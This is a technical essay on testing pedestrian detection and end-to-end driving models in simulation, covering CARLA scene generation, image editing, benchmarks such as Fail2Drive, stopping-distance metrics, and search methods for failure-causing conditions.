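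On ice, with braking at 2 m/s², the same car needs about 62 metres to stop. If a tester adds snow to the image but leaves the simulated road dry, the car will brake with more grip than a snowy road would give it. Baresi and colleagues left out snow and rain because reduced grip can require different steering on the same road.

Giving the planning software the pedestrian's true position cannot replace the stopping-distance calculation, because a poor planner can still hit a pedestrian whom a careful driver would avoid. Another option is to have humans drive the scene. Kowol (2023), in *Improving Neural Networks for Automated Driving using Corner Cases and Sensorfusion*, built a rig that lets two human drivers judge critical situations in CARLA. He used it to produce difficult scenes for training, but a similar rig could show whether attentive drivers avoid a particular collision.

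### Seeds and labels

A simulator computes its "random" choices, such as which accessories people carry and where the traffic goes, from one starting number, the seed. The choices repeat if the seed, settings and software version stay the same and, in CARLA, if the simulator runs in synchronous mode. Riaz and colleagues package their program in software containers that fix the versions, including CARLA 0.9.13. They also reload the simulated town after each clip, because CARLA builds up leftover data that its programming interface cannot fully clear.

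The simulator's labels are exact but can still be unsuitable for testing a detector. Riaz and colleagues annotate a pedestrian who meets four conditions: being less than 70 metres away, being in front of the camera, having a bounding box of at least 15 by 30 pixels (8 by 15 beyond 50 metres), and being inside the image. None of these conditions accounts for objects between the camera and the pedestrian, so someone completely hidden by a bus could meet all four and would then count as a miss.

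CARLA can also produce an image that labels what each pixel belongs to, which the tester can use to measure how much of the person is visible. It helps to record the first frame in which the visible part exceeds a chosen minimum, because expecting a response before then would be unfair.

Behaviour needs the same care. ARCANE-PedSynth labels a person as crossing only if the behaviour program is in one of its crossing states and the person is on a driving lane. The second condition excludes people who have decided to cross but are still on the pavement.

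### Editing real images together with their labels

Everything so far depends on the simulator's graphics and its stock of figures. One way to avoid both limits is to start with real photographs. Woodlief and colleagues take labelled images from Cityscapes and change each image and its labels together. They implemented three changes: adding a car, adding a person and repainting a car.

To add a person, the program picks a base image that contains a road and a person from another image who is at least 50 pixels tall and not hidden. It then checks three things:

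- **Perspective:** the two images must have their vanishing points in the same quarter of the picture.
- **Place:** the lower left corner of the person's box must be on the road.
- **Light:** the person's median brightness must be within about 2% of that of the area they will cover.

If the checks pass, the program copies the person's pixels to the same position in the base image and writes "person" into the label map inside the same outline. This takes about 0.64 seconds. Labelling a new image by hand takes more than 90 minutes on average, according to earlier work cited in the paper.

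They made 150,000 images in this way and ran five leading segmentation systems on them. These systems assign a class to every pixel rather than drawing boxes, so the results do not carry over directly to pedestrian detectors. An image counted as a possible failure if the share of correctly classified pixels fell by at least one percentage point compared with the original. Only 884 images met this threshold for at least one system. Across the five systems, added cars caused 877 possible failures, added people caused 280 and repainted cars caused 53.

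Many of these failures came from invalid images. When the drop was between 1 and 5 points, invalid images caused 11% to 43% of the apparent failures, depending on the system. When it was between 5 and 10 points, they caused 47% to 75% for four of the systems and 0% for the fifth. The proportion tends to be higher among the larger drops, probably because an invalid image is more likely to disrupt detection badly. Someone who looks only at the largest drops will therefore see many invalid images, though each takes only a few seconds to check. The researchers give no rate of invalid images for the full set of 150,000.

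Some pasted cars were too small for their surroundings or had bright reflections under a cloudy sky. The program never adds shadows. In one image, it pasted a car over a person walking a dog. The label map is still correct, because those pixels now show a car. But if the program didn't also delete the hidden person from a separate list of pedestrian boxes, that list would be wrong, and a detector would be penalized for missing someone the edit had erased.

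The pasted people also come from the same collection as the background, so they look similar to the people a Cityscapes detector was trained on, though they may appear in new places. Fishyscapes, another test set, overlays Cityscapes images with objects from a different image collection or from the internet. This allows much stranger objects, but those photographed with another camera in different light are harder to blend in.

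Woodlief and colleagues tried two extensions without success. They removed cars from images and filled in the road, but this left visible distortions where the cars had been. They also trained a network on over 48,000 images to reject bad edits automatically, but it learned to tell edited images from originals, not good edits from bad ones.

### Repainting simulator images

Baresi and colleagues start with simulator images and use diffusion models to change the surroundings. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. Starting from noise and following a text description, it produces a new image step by step. They compared three ways of using one:

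- **Instruction editing** takes the whole simulator image and a command such as "change season to autumn", and redraws everything.
- **Inpainting** also takes a mask from the simulator that marks the road. It leaves the road's pixels alone and paints new surroundings from a text description.
- **Inpainting with refinement** adds some noise to the inpainted picture and cleans it up again, guided by the edges in the original, so that the old and new parts fit together better.

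The labels stay correct only if the things they describe stay in place. To check this, a second network marks the road in the original and new images, and the program scores how well the two markings match, from 0 to 1. It discards any image that scores below 0.9 and tries again. It rejected about 48% of the images from instruction editing, 12% from inpainting with refinement and less than 1% from plain inpainting.

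These rates are not quite the rates of invalid images, because the check makes mistakes. The researchers showed people 108 pairs of pictures, half of which the check had accepted, and asked whether the road was the same. The participants reached agreement on 87 pairs:

| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepted the image | 48 | 3 |
| Check rejected the image | 16 | 20 |

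The paper reports that the check wrongly accepted 3% of the images, as a share of all 87 pairs. Of the 51 accepted images, 3 were invalid, or 6%, which is the rate that matters to someone using them. Of the 36 rejected images, 16 were valid. If these proportions hold for instruction editing alone, its true rate of invalid images is about 0.48 × 20/36 + 0.52 × 3/51, or 30%. This estimate is rough because the human judgements cover all three methods together.

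Images that pass the check can still produce misleading test results. Baresi and colleagues tested DAVE-2, a network that keeps a car in its lane, in dust storms, in forests and at night. It left the lane 66 times with instruction editing, 7 times with inpainting and 4 times with refinement. The conditions had the same names for all three methods, so most of the 66 failures must depend on how instruction editing draws them. Baresi and colleagues suggest that its images are less realistic and also further from the training data. The 66 failures are therefore weak evidence that DAVE-2 has a problem with real dust storms.

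Diffusion models are also slow, and they may render the same tree differently in successive frames. The researchers therefore trained a smaller, faster network for each condition to imitate the diffusion model's output. Each network takes 12 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.9 to 2.2 seconds for the diffusion models, and using one lengthened a test run only from 15.7 to 16 minutes.

These first experiments included no pedestrians. Inpainting with a mask that protects only the road could paint over someone standing on the pavement. For a trial in CARLA, Baresi and colleagues extended the mask and the check to pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights. InterFuser, a driving system with three cameras and a lidar, committed no infractions in the ten original scenarios. With edited images, it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles. The researchers do not say how often the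 editing erased or distorted a pedestrian.

A score for the whole class could miss such an error. Suppose an image shows two nearby people of 4,000 pixels each and a distant one of 300. If the edit erases the distant person, a score computed like IoU would be 8,000 / 8,300 = 0.96, and the image would pass. Comparing outlines would also miss an edit that turned a wheelchair into a bicycle of about the same shape. Checking each person's outline separately would catch the missing person but not the altered wheelchair.

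Plain inpainting protects the pedestrian by leaving the person's pixels unchanged, so someone lit by the midday sun may end up in a night scene. The refinement step can soften the contrast, but it redraws the person in the process. The lidar readings don't change, so they still show clear air when a dust storm fills the camera image.

### Rebuilding real streets with new pedestrians

In *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) rebuild real streets in 3D and add pedestrians who move in risky ways. Their dataset, HazardPed, comes from 10,352 traffic videos. After filtering, it contains 422 scenarios in which a vehicle and a pedestrian come into conflict, and 857 clips of human movement with text descriptions. In 271 of these clips, people react to danger.

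Their generator, ControlPed, first plans a path. It takes a pedestrian and a vehicle from a nuScenes recording, considers points where the two could meet, and gives each point a cost:

cost = required turn / 180° + change in speed / top speed

Suppose a pedestrian is walking at 1.4 m/s and has a top speed of 3 m/s. Meeting the car by turning 45° and speeding up to 2 m/s carries a penalty of 0.25 for the turn plus 0.2 for the change in speed, or 0.45. Going straight on at 3 m/s carries a penalty of 0 + 0.53 = 0.53. The program chooses at random, but lower penalties are more likely to be chosen, so it tends to avoid abrupt changes. A diffusion model trained on the real conflicts then produces the path, and the program updates the pedestrian's direction every 0.4 seconds.

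A second diffusion model turns the path into body movements that follow a text description. A third stage puts the moving figure into the street, which the researchers have reconstructed from the recording using Gaussian splatting, a technique that represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured 3D blobs. The output is video from all the car's cameras. Since the program sets the figure's position, the true position is known in every frame.

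The figure can float above the road or sink into it, because the movement model and the reconstructed street have no common ground level. ControlPed corrects this in each frame. If the ground is at a height of 2.0 metres and the lowest point of the body is 0.9 metres below the hips, it places the hips at 2.9 metres.

The movement may also fail to match its description. When the text described crouching, CondMDI, an older model that the researchers retrained for comparison, generated pedestrians that stayed upright and only moved their arms, so a test of crouching pedestrians made with it would have tested standing ones. For low postures, ControlPed's hip height was off by 6.8 centimetres on average. The researchers kept 88 rendered scenes after human inspection but do not report how many they rejected.

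Seven driving systems scored an average of 88.8 in the reconstructed streets and 47.4 after the dangerous pedestrians were inserted. Both sets of images come from the same reconstruction, so its general look can't explain the difference, but the look of the inserted figures might explain some of it. The researchers could have tested this by inserting the same figures walking harmlessly along the pavement.

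It is also uncertain how many of the collisions a careful driver would have avoided. ControlPed aims the pedestrian at the vehicle, with targets ranging from grazing contact to deep overlap. It filters the paths by walking speed and position, but these filters do not show that a car could have stopped. The tests are also not closed-loop, so a system gets no benefit from starting to brake.

Other models generate driving video directly, without a 3D scene. Baresi and colleagues argued in 2024 that such models, including DriveGAN, suit training better than testing because their learned physics can get collisions wrong. A model that outputs only video also provides no record of where the pedestrians are, so someone has to draw the boxes by hand or use another detector, which may miss the same unfamiliar pedestrians as the one under test.

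## Measuring what one unfamiliar condition does

If a detector misses a simulated wheelchair user in 20% of the images, the wheelchair may be the cause, or the detector may miss 20% of all pedestrians on that stretch of road. To find out, the tester needs a second scene that is identical except that the pedestrian has no wheelchair. The tester also needs a measure that separates dangerous errors from harmless ones, which a count of misses does not do.

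### Errors in single images

Most evaluations start with two rates:

- miss rate = missed pedestrians / pedestrians present
- false positives per image = false positives / images

Both depend on the confidence threshold. To compare two detectors, a tester should set each threshold so that both produce the same number of false positives per image. To compare two scenes with one detector, the tester should use the same threshold for both, since the car will use the same one on every road.

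At ten images a second, SMIRK's limit of one false positive per thousand images allows 36 false positives an hour, which is far too many if the car brakes for each one. A system can filter out many of them by waiting until a detection appears in several consecutive images, but this also delays its reaction to real people.

The order of the misses also matters. If a car drives at 50 km/h towards someone standing in its lane, and its camera records ten images a second starting 50 metres away, the car moves 1.39 metres between images and records 36 before reaching the person. One detector misses every other image, starting with the first, and another misses the first 18. Both have a miss rate of 50%, but the first finds the person at 48.6 metres and the second at 25 metres. Recording the longest run of consecutive misses, and the distance at which it ends, distinguishes the two detectors. However,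 the first detector would never trigger a braking system that requires three detections in a row.

Benchmarks often report miss rates for subsets of pedestrians, such as those above a certain height in pixels. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) argue that the current subset-based measures hinder evaluation suited to the application, and they propose using image segmentation to improve the evaluation.

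### Which misses the car can make good

With one second to react and braking at 7 m/s², as in the earlier example, a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) needs about 28 metres to stop. It covers the first 13.9 metres before the brakes act. If the detector first finds the person at a distance *d* between 13.9 and 27.7 metres, the car hits them at

impact speed = √(13.9² − 2 × 7 × (*d* − 13.9))

Applied to the approach from 50 metres, this gives:

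| Consecutive misses from 50 m | First detection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 m | Stops 22 m short |
| 10 | 36.1 m | Stops 8 m short |
| 16 | 27.8 m | Stops just short |
| 18 | 25.0 m | Hits the person at 22 km/h |
| 20 | 22.2 m | Hits the person at 31 km/h |
| 25 | 15.3 m | Hits the person at 47 km/h |

The car still stops in time if the detector misses the pedestrian the first 16 times, but two more misses, a fifth of a second, lead to an impact at 22 km/h. How many misses still allow the car to stop depends on where the person first becomes visible. If they step out from behind a van 30 metres ahead, the car can stop in time only if the detector misses them no more than once.

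The assumed reaction time has a large effect. If it is half a second instead of one, the stopping distance falls to about 21 metres, and the car could still stop in time after 21 missed detections starting from 50 metres away. A tester should therefore use the reaction time and braking of the actual system, including any delay from waiting for repeated detections.

### Scoring each pedestrian by distance

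In *From Evaluation to Verification* (2021), Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues proposed a measure that can be compared directly with a stopping distance. They trained a network on CARLA images to assign a class to every pixel, then calculated the IoU separately for each of 1,196 pedestrians in the test images, 2 to 120 metres away. The average IoU fell roughly linearly with distance.

Their measure is the distance up to which every pedestrian reaches a chosen IoU. It was 33 metres for an IoU of 0.5 and 54 metres for 0.15. Under the assumptions above, 33 metres is enough to stop from about 56 km/h. At 70 km/h the car needs 46 metres, so it could stop in time only if an IoU of 0.15 is good enough. That depends on the planning software, since a rough patch of pixels may be enough to trigger the brakes but not to steer around someone.

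These results are for familiar conditions, since the training and test images came from the same virtual town in daylight. To measure the effect of a wheelchair, a tester would calculate the distance twice, once for walkers and once for wheelchair users in the same places. A drop from 60 to 50 metres would still leave a car travelling at 50 km/h enough room to stop, but a drop from 33 to 20 metres would not.

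The measure depends on the worst case, so a single pedestrian can determine it. This suits a safety test but makes the measure vulnerable to wrong labels. Lyssenko and colleagues traced one apparent miss, at about 52 metres, to a labelling error in which one bounding box contained two people standing far apart. More test images can only lower the distance, so a small test set can make the network look safer than it is. Even if all 1,196 pedestrians had stood within 33 metres, detecting all of them would rule out only miss rates above about 0.25%, at 95% confidence.

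*Instance Segmentation in CARLA*, by the same group, examines the box problem more closely. The CARLA version they used could not distinguish individual pedestrians in its label images, so their earlier method had estimated a person's distance from all the pedestrian pixels inside that person's box. In a crowd, many of those pixels belong to other people. The method placed one person, who was 36 metres away and mostly hidden behind another, at about 15 metres. Missing that person could then look like a critical failure, although the car still had room to stop. The researchers corrected this by tracing each pixel back to a position in the 3D scene and checking whose body it belonged to.

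Distance also doesn't reflect movement. Someone 20 metres ahead walking away from the road may be in less danger than someone 35 metres ahead running into it. *Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2022) therefore calculates where people could move next and relates the worst-case threat to detection quality. *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation* uses a similar calculation that also accounts for how the car and the obstacle respond to each other. These measures reflect the actual danger more closely but require more assumptions about how people behave, which is a problem when the unfamiliar condition is the behaviour itself.

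### Measuring what the car does

A closed-loop test replaces part of this calculation with observation. The basic measure is whether the car hits anyone. Impact speed adds severity, since collisions at 22 km/h and 47 km/h would otherwise count the same. For runs without a collision, the closest distance between the car and a person distinguishes a stop 10 centimetres away from one 22 metres away. Short distances need to be interpreted in context, though, since a car can safely pass within a metre or two of someone standing on the pavement.

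Good scores on recorded images don't guarantee good driving. *Bench2Drive*, a CARLA benchmark from 2024, was a response to this problem, as many driving models had been tested only on recordings. The image score and the driving result can differ in either direction, as *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) shows with TransFuser++, a model that combines a camera with lidar. When cars were parked at odd angles, the model often drew boxes at the usual angle but sometimes steered around the cars anyway. When the whole road was blocked, it correctly detected a vehicle in front of it but planned to continue at full speed, and crashed.

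Many CARLA benchmarks combine the results into two scores. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the success rate as the share of routes that the car completes in time without any infraction, and the driving score as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. If hitting a pedestrian carried a factor of 0.5, a car that hit one person and then finished the route would score 50 for driving and zero for success. Neither score records how fast the car was going when it hit the person.

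### Changing one thing at a time

In a paired test, the car drives the same route twice in the same traffic, and the tester changes only the condition under study for the second run. If the car fails only on the second run, a sharp bend or a badly placed van is unlikely to be the cause, because both were there the first time.

Two runs can still differ by chance. Ling and colleagues report a success rate of 67.27% for SimLingo, a driving model discussed below, with a scatter of 2.11 percentage points between repeated runs on the same benchmark. A tester should therefore repeat each pair with several random seeds and be wary of small differences.

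Fail2Drive, released in April 2026, applies this design to complete driving models in CARLA. It has 100 pairs of routes in one large virtual town, and the 200 routes average 219 metres. Each pair consists of a familiar route, with a standard CARLA situation or none, and a changed route. The changes fall into 17 scenario classes, including animals on the road, unusual obstacles and missing brake lights. The rules forbid training on the new scenarios but allow general pretraining on other images, so a model's training data may have included photographs of deer.

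Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned driving models with three seeds each. They also extended PDMLite, a rule-based driving program, to handle the new scenarios. PDMLite takes its information directly from the simulator, and they used it to check that a scenario could be solved.

| Model | Input | Success, familiar routes | Success, changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
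| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | Simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

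The expert's 95.3% shows that nearly all the changed routes are physically solvable, so an impossible stopping distance can rarely explain a learned model's failure. It does not show that the hazards are visible in the camera image, because the expert doesn't rely on one. Visibility still needs a separate check, in which people look at the images.

### What the 23.1% and 22.8% drops mean

SimLingo, which combines a front camera with a language model, had a driving score of 82.6 on the familiar routes and 71.7 on the changed ones. Its success rate fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. Fail2Drive combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low:

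- familiar routes: 2 × 82.6 × 79.3 / (82.6 + 79.3) = 80.9
- changed routes: 2 × 71.7 × 55.0 / (71.7 + 55.0) = 62.2

The combined score fell by 18.7 points from 80.9, a 23.1% drop. The success rate fell proportionally more than the driving score (30.6% against 13.2%), as one would expect if many of the new failures were single infractions on routes the car otherwise completed.

The benchmark's headline result is an average drop in success rate of 22.8%, calculated from the seven relative drops in the table and excluding the expert. The average success rate fell from 63.0% to 48.0%, a drop of 15.0 percentage points, so reading the 22.8% as percentage points would overestimate the effect by about half.

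Relative changes can mislead when a model's baseline score is low. UniAD's combined score was 84.2% higher on the changed routes that required steering around something than on the familiar ones, but it rose only from about 7 to 13 out of 100. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore base their detailed analysis on the four models that scored above 70 on the familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0.

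On the familiar routes, TCP's average driving score (24.7) is lower than its success rate (39.1%). This would be impossible if every successful route earned a full driving score, as the definitions above imply. The driving score presumably penalises something that the success rate ignores, such as driving too slowly.

### People in the lane, animals and crowds

Six of the 17 classes involve pedestrians, pictures of them, or animals in their place:

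| Scenario class | Familiar route | Changed route |
|---|---|---|
| PedestriansOnRoad | No added hazard | A group walks along the lane ahead of the car |
| ConstructionPedestrian | The car passes a construction site | A pedestrian crosses while the car passes the site |
| PedestrianOtherBlocker | A pedestrian emerges from behind a standard CARLA object | A pedestrian emerges from behind an unfamiliar object |
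| Animals | A pedestrian crosses | An animal crosses |
| PedestrianCrowd | No pedestrians | A crowd stands on the pavement |
| ImageOnObject | No picture | A picture of a child or a red light hangs on an advertisement or bus stop |

The people walking along the lane caused one of the largest drops in score. SimLingo hit someone in 87% of cases, and its combined score fell from 98.50 to 19.68. In one example, it planned to slow down but still ran into the group. The models often drove too close and collided when the people paused. HiP-AD sometimes tried to overtake them, with mixed results.

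SimLingo can also describe its driving in words, and here it often mentioned following a car or cyclist that did not exist. This suggests that it failed to recognise the people, but these descriptions are weak evidence of why the car moved as it did. Ling and colleagues ran SimLingo with and without its language output on another benchmark and found that the language helped on 14.5% of routes, hurt on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest.

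The familiar route in this pair has no pedestrians, so a model that could not detect anyone would pass it. The drop from 98.50 to 19.68 therefore combines the effect of having people in the way with the effect of their unfamiliar behaviour. To isolate the effect of the behaviour, a tester could use the same people at the same place in both runs, and have them cross the road in the first and walk along it in the second.

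The animal scenes allow a cleaner comparison, since something crosses the road in both routes. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to respond correctly to animals with a vaguely human build, such as deer and zebras. They often misclassified or ignored low, compact animals, such as pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD tended to draw a pedestrian box around the animal's legs. That box would be a false positive in an image-level test, but in closed-loop driving it makes the car brake for the animal. The results also give some reason to worry about the detection of people who are not standing, such as someone crawling or sitting on the road, though the benchmark did not test this.

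The correct response to crowds on the pavement is to drive on normally. Gerstenecker and colleagues included them because recent CARLA scenarios contain pedestrians only where they matter to the task, so a model might learn to brake whenever it detects one. They don't score crowds separately but report an average for all the scenes that need no reaction, including roadworks in another lane and printed pictures. In this group, SimLingo's combined score fell by 5.9% and TransFuser++'s by 2.2%, while HiP-AD's rose by 4.1%. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 also drove about 10% slower. Such needless caution barely affects the number of collisions, which is a reason to record speed as well.

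### Unfamiliar behaviour against unfamiliar appearance

Averaged over the four strongest models, the combined score fell most, by 53.6%, in scenarios that called for unfamiliar behaviour, such as following pedestrians or waiting at a blocked road. It fell by only 7.2% in scenarios where the car had to brake or give way as usual but the object looked or moved differently, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a car without brake lights.

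The sevenfold difference between the drops for unfamiliar behaviour and unfamiliar appearance doesn't measure their relative harm, because the familiar routes are not all alike. In three of the four behaviour classes, the familiar route has no hazard, so the drop includes the difficulty of the hazard itself. In the appearance classes, the familiar route already contains a pedestrian, a vehicle or a stop sign that requires a response, and the test changes only some feature of it. Appearance also mattered much more when the car had to steer around an object instead of braking, with an average drop of 33.6% in those scenes.

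One class in the behaviour group mixes the two kinds of change. It puts a wall across the road, and in four out of five cases the wall has a picture of a road on it. All four models' scores fell from around 100 to zero. A model may have failed because it mistook the picture for a real road, or because it had never learned to wait at an obstacle it could not pass.

These averages also come from few scenes. The 100 pairs are split among 17 classes, so each class has about six pairs, or about 18 runs per condition with three seeds. A drop like SimLingo's behind the walking group is far too large to be noise, but a difference of a few points within one class could be.

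### Failures that detection cannot explain

PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of surrounding objects from the simulator instead of camera images, so it cannot miss a pedestrian the way a detector can. It still had the largest relative drop in success rate of the seven learned models, 31.8%. On fully blocked roads, its combined score fell by 69.5%, even though it received the obstacle's position. When the researchers removed the traffic cones from the construction scenes and left only the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to zero, apparently because it had learned to change lanes in response to cones rather than obstacles in its path.

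Such failures must come from how PlanT turns positions into driving decisions. A model with cameras can fail in the same way, so SimLingo's lower score on a changed route does not show that its perception failed. This limits Fail2Drive as a test of pedestrian detectors, because it measures whether a complete driving system handles a change. A developer who responded to a low score by adding pictures of pedestrians to the training data might be fixing the wrong part.

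Subtracting PlanT's drop from SimLingo's does not give the share due to perception, because the two models also make decisions differently. To measure that share, a tester has to keep the same planner and vary only its input. Suppose a car with its own detector succeeds on 90% of the familiar routes and 50% of the changed ones, a drop of 40 points. When the same planner receives the true positions instead, the car succeeds on 92% and 80%, a drop of 12 points. Perfect detection would then remove 28 of the 40 points, and removing the other 12 would require a better planner.

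This requires a system with a detector that can be bypassed, and models such as SimLingo, which go from images to driving commands in one network, have no separate detector. If a model outputs bounding boxes, the tester can at least save them and inspect those from the moments before each crash. When TransFuser++ hit unfamiliar obstacles, the lidar readings clearly showed an obstacle with no box around it, which suggests that detection failed. In its crash at the blocked road, the obstacle had a box, and a more accurate detector would not have helped.

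## Searching for combinations that cause failure

Changing one condition at a time cannot reveal a failure that occurs only when two conditions are combined. A detector may find a pedestrian through light smoke, and also through a few drops of water on the lens, but not through both. A tester can pick some pairs by hand, but as the number of conditions grows, there are soon too many pairs to choose from.

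*SiMOOD* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that searches for such combinations in CARLA. It draws on 175 image disturbances in 15 categories, each with several levels of strength. Their order can matter, so a full search would cover 175 × 174 = 30,450 ordered pairs. At ten seconds per simulation, running every pair once would take three and a half days, and running all 5.3 million ordered triples would take 20 months. Some of the 175 settings have no effect, so the number of useful combinations is somewhat lower, but these times cover only one street, one pedestrian and one speed.

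### Breeding combinations of disturbances

A search avoids most of these runs by using earlier results to choose what to try next. SiMOOD uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of combinations and creates new ones from the most promising. To test a combination, SiMOOD applies it to every image the simulated camera records during a drive, then checks for hazards.

A genetic algorithm for this kind of task typically works as follows (the distances are invented):

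1. The program encodes each combination as an ordered list, such as "light smoke, wet lens", and starts with a random population of lists.
2. It runs the scene with each list and computes a fitness score, for instance how far from the pedestrian the car stops. The car stops 4 metres away with "light smoke, wet lens", 6 metres away with "darkness, blur" and 12 metres away with "snow, noise".
3. It selects the lists with the shortest distances as parents.
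4. It combines parts of two parents, which is called crossover. The new list "light smoke, blur" brings the car to within 1 metre.
5. It makes a small random change, or mutation, such as replacing light smoke with medium smoke. Now the car hits the pedestrian.
6. It repeats the cycle with the new lists until it has used up its budget of simulations.

The method relies on a score that records more than whether the car crashed. Otherwise, the three lists in step 2 would score the same, and the program would have no basis for choosing smoke over snow. The method also relies on similar combinations having similar results. If only one pair in 30,450 causes a crash and its neighbours are all harmless, breeding finds it no faster than random search.

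Ferreira and colleagues found some hazards that needed only one disturbance. The car hit a pedestrian in heavy smoke. It also hit a fallen tree that the detector had missed, and condensed water on the lens caused a false detection. Other hazards needed two disturbances together, which could cause a hazard even at a lower strength, although the detector found the pedestrian under either one alone. These combined hazards are the more valuable results, because testing the disturbances one by one would have missed them. The crash in heavy smoke is harder to interpret, since smoke that thick might also hide a pedestrian from a human driver.

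Applying the same disturbances in a different order changed the image slightly and could change the outcome. On a real car, the order is often fixed. Smoke is in the air, water is on the lens, and noise arises in the sensor behind it, so a realistic program would add the smoke first and the noise last, and a crash that occurs only in the reverse order is an artifact of the software.

*SiMOOD* reports that the search cuts the time needed to find a set of hazards by at least a factor of ten. The search has little advantage where hazards are so common that random tests find them quickly. The researchers tested only one detector, YOLO v6, in variations of one fixed scenario. A newer detector may fail on different combinations, but the code is public, so testers can repeat the search with a current model.

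### Changing the pedestrian's path, speed and surroundings

SiMOOD changes the camera image, but a search can also change the scene itself. Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues (2021) did this in *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*. They tested Baidu's driving system Apollo in the SVL simulator, with a pedestrian crossing the road from the right.

Each test is a list of numbers between −1 and +1. The numbers set the points along the pedestrian's path, the speed and colour of each road user, the time of day, and the rain, fog, cloudiness, wetness and road damage. The program converts each number to a real setting:

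setting = (number + 1) × (maximum − minimum) / 2 + minimum

If the time of day can range from 7:00 to 17:00, the number 0.5 becomes 1.5 × 5 + 7 = 14.5, or 14:30. The search then tries to make this score as low as possible:

score = total distance to others − length of journey − 1,000 × accidents

The first term adds up the distances between the car and everyone else at every time step. The second favours longer journeys, so that a run in which the car barely moves does not count as an interesting test.

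Using the total distance is questionable because a run with a collision can score the same as a run without one. Suppose a run has 100 time steps, one pedestrian and a journey of 60 metres. If the car's average distance from the pedestrian is 20 metres and there is no collision, the score is 2,000 − 60 = 1,940. If the average distance is 30 metres and the run ends in a collision, the score is 3,000 − 60 − 1,000 = 1,940. The shortest distance would be a better guide, because it measures how close the car came to hitting someone.

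To choose a parent, the program draws a few lists at random and takes the one with the lowest score. It then has a 95% chance of slightly changing the parent's numbers. The program does not use crossover because Ebadi and colleagues feared that it could upset the fixed order of the parameters. This reason is not convincing, since a crossover that takes each number from the same position in one of the parents would keep the order.

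The search was limited to 200 simulations of about ten seconds each, or a little over half an hour in total. It produced twice as many collisions as random tests with the same limit. Its failures were also more varied, with an average distance of 4.1 to 4.7 between the lists of numbers that caused them, compared with 3.2 to 4.2 for random tests.

Despite the paper's title, these results reveal little about pedestrian detection, because the simulator gave Apollo the true positions of everyone on the road and no camera-based detector was used. Clothing colour and daylight presumably had no effect on Apollo, but they still count in the measure of variety, so two collisions that differ only in the pedestrian's clothing colour count as different.

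Many of the collisions also failed to recur when the researchers repeated a test with the same settings, mainly because Apollo does not behave the same way each time. This is a particular problem for a search. If every test in a set of 200 has a 5% chance of a collision, about ten will end in a collision by chance, and the program will select those ten as the most promising parents. Rerunning each failure several times and reporting how often it recurs would separate persistent faults from chance collisions.

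Later searches find or describe critical scenes in different ways. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) presents SimsV, which also found collisions involving Apollo in the same simulator. *CORTEX-AVD* (2025) starts from a text description, builds the scene with CARLA and the scene-description language Scenic, and adjusts the scene's parameters with a genetic algorithm. Starting from text makes a search easier to set up, but someone still has to think of the situation.

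### Measuring how nearly a requirement fails

A search can also take its score directly from a safety requirement. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) introduced Sim-ATAV, a test framework that does this with signal temporal logic, a language for writing requirements about how values change over time. A simplified requirement might be that whenever the car is moving faster than 0.1 m/s, the nearest person in front of it is more than 0.5 metres away.

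The logic turns this sentence into a number, called the robustness. The car satisfies the requirement at a given moment if it is slow enough or far enough away, so the program takes the larger of the two margins. The requirement must hold throughout the run, so the worst moment decides:

robustness = lowest value during the run of max(0.1 − speed, distance − 0.5)

Here are the values at the worst moment of three invented runs:

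| Run | Speed margin | Distance margin | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 3 m away at 5 m/s | −4.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Touches the person at 0.3 m/s | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Hits the person at 8 m/s | −7.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The number is positive if the car met the requirement and negative if it did not. The scaling needs care because the formula compares metres with metres per second. In this version, impacts at 2 m/s and 8 m/s both score −0.5.

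Tuncali and colleagues searched for robustness values as close to zero as possible, where the car barely hits or barely misses something, rather than for the lowest value, which should lead to the worst crash. They argue that these near-zero cases show designers where safe behaviour ends, and that testers should look for avoidable collisions rather than ones that a pedestrian's sudden move makes inevitable.

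The test scene is a one-way street with parked cars. A pedestrian steps out between two of them, walks to the far lane and turns back. The tester can vary the colours and models of five cars, the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers, the walking speed, the starting positions of the test car and another car, and whether there is fog. Even with the positions and speed limited to four values each, there are about 31 billion combinations.

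Sim-ATAV first runs 47 tests chosen so that every pair of values occurs at least once. It then uses simulated annealing to vary only the positions and the walking speed in the tests with robustness closest to zero. Simulated annealing makes small random changes and keeps those that improve the score. Early on, it also accepts some changes that make the score worse, to avoid getting stuck near the first promising result.

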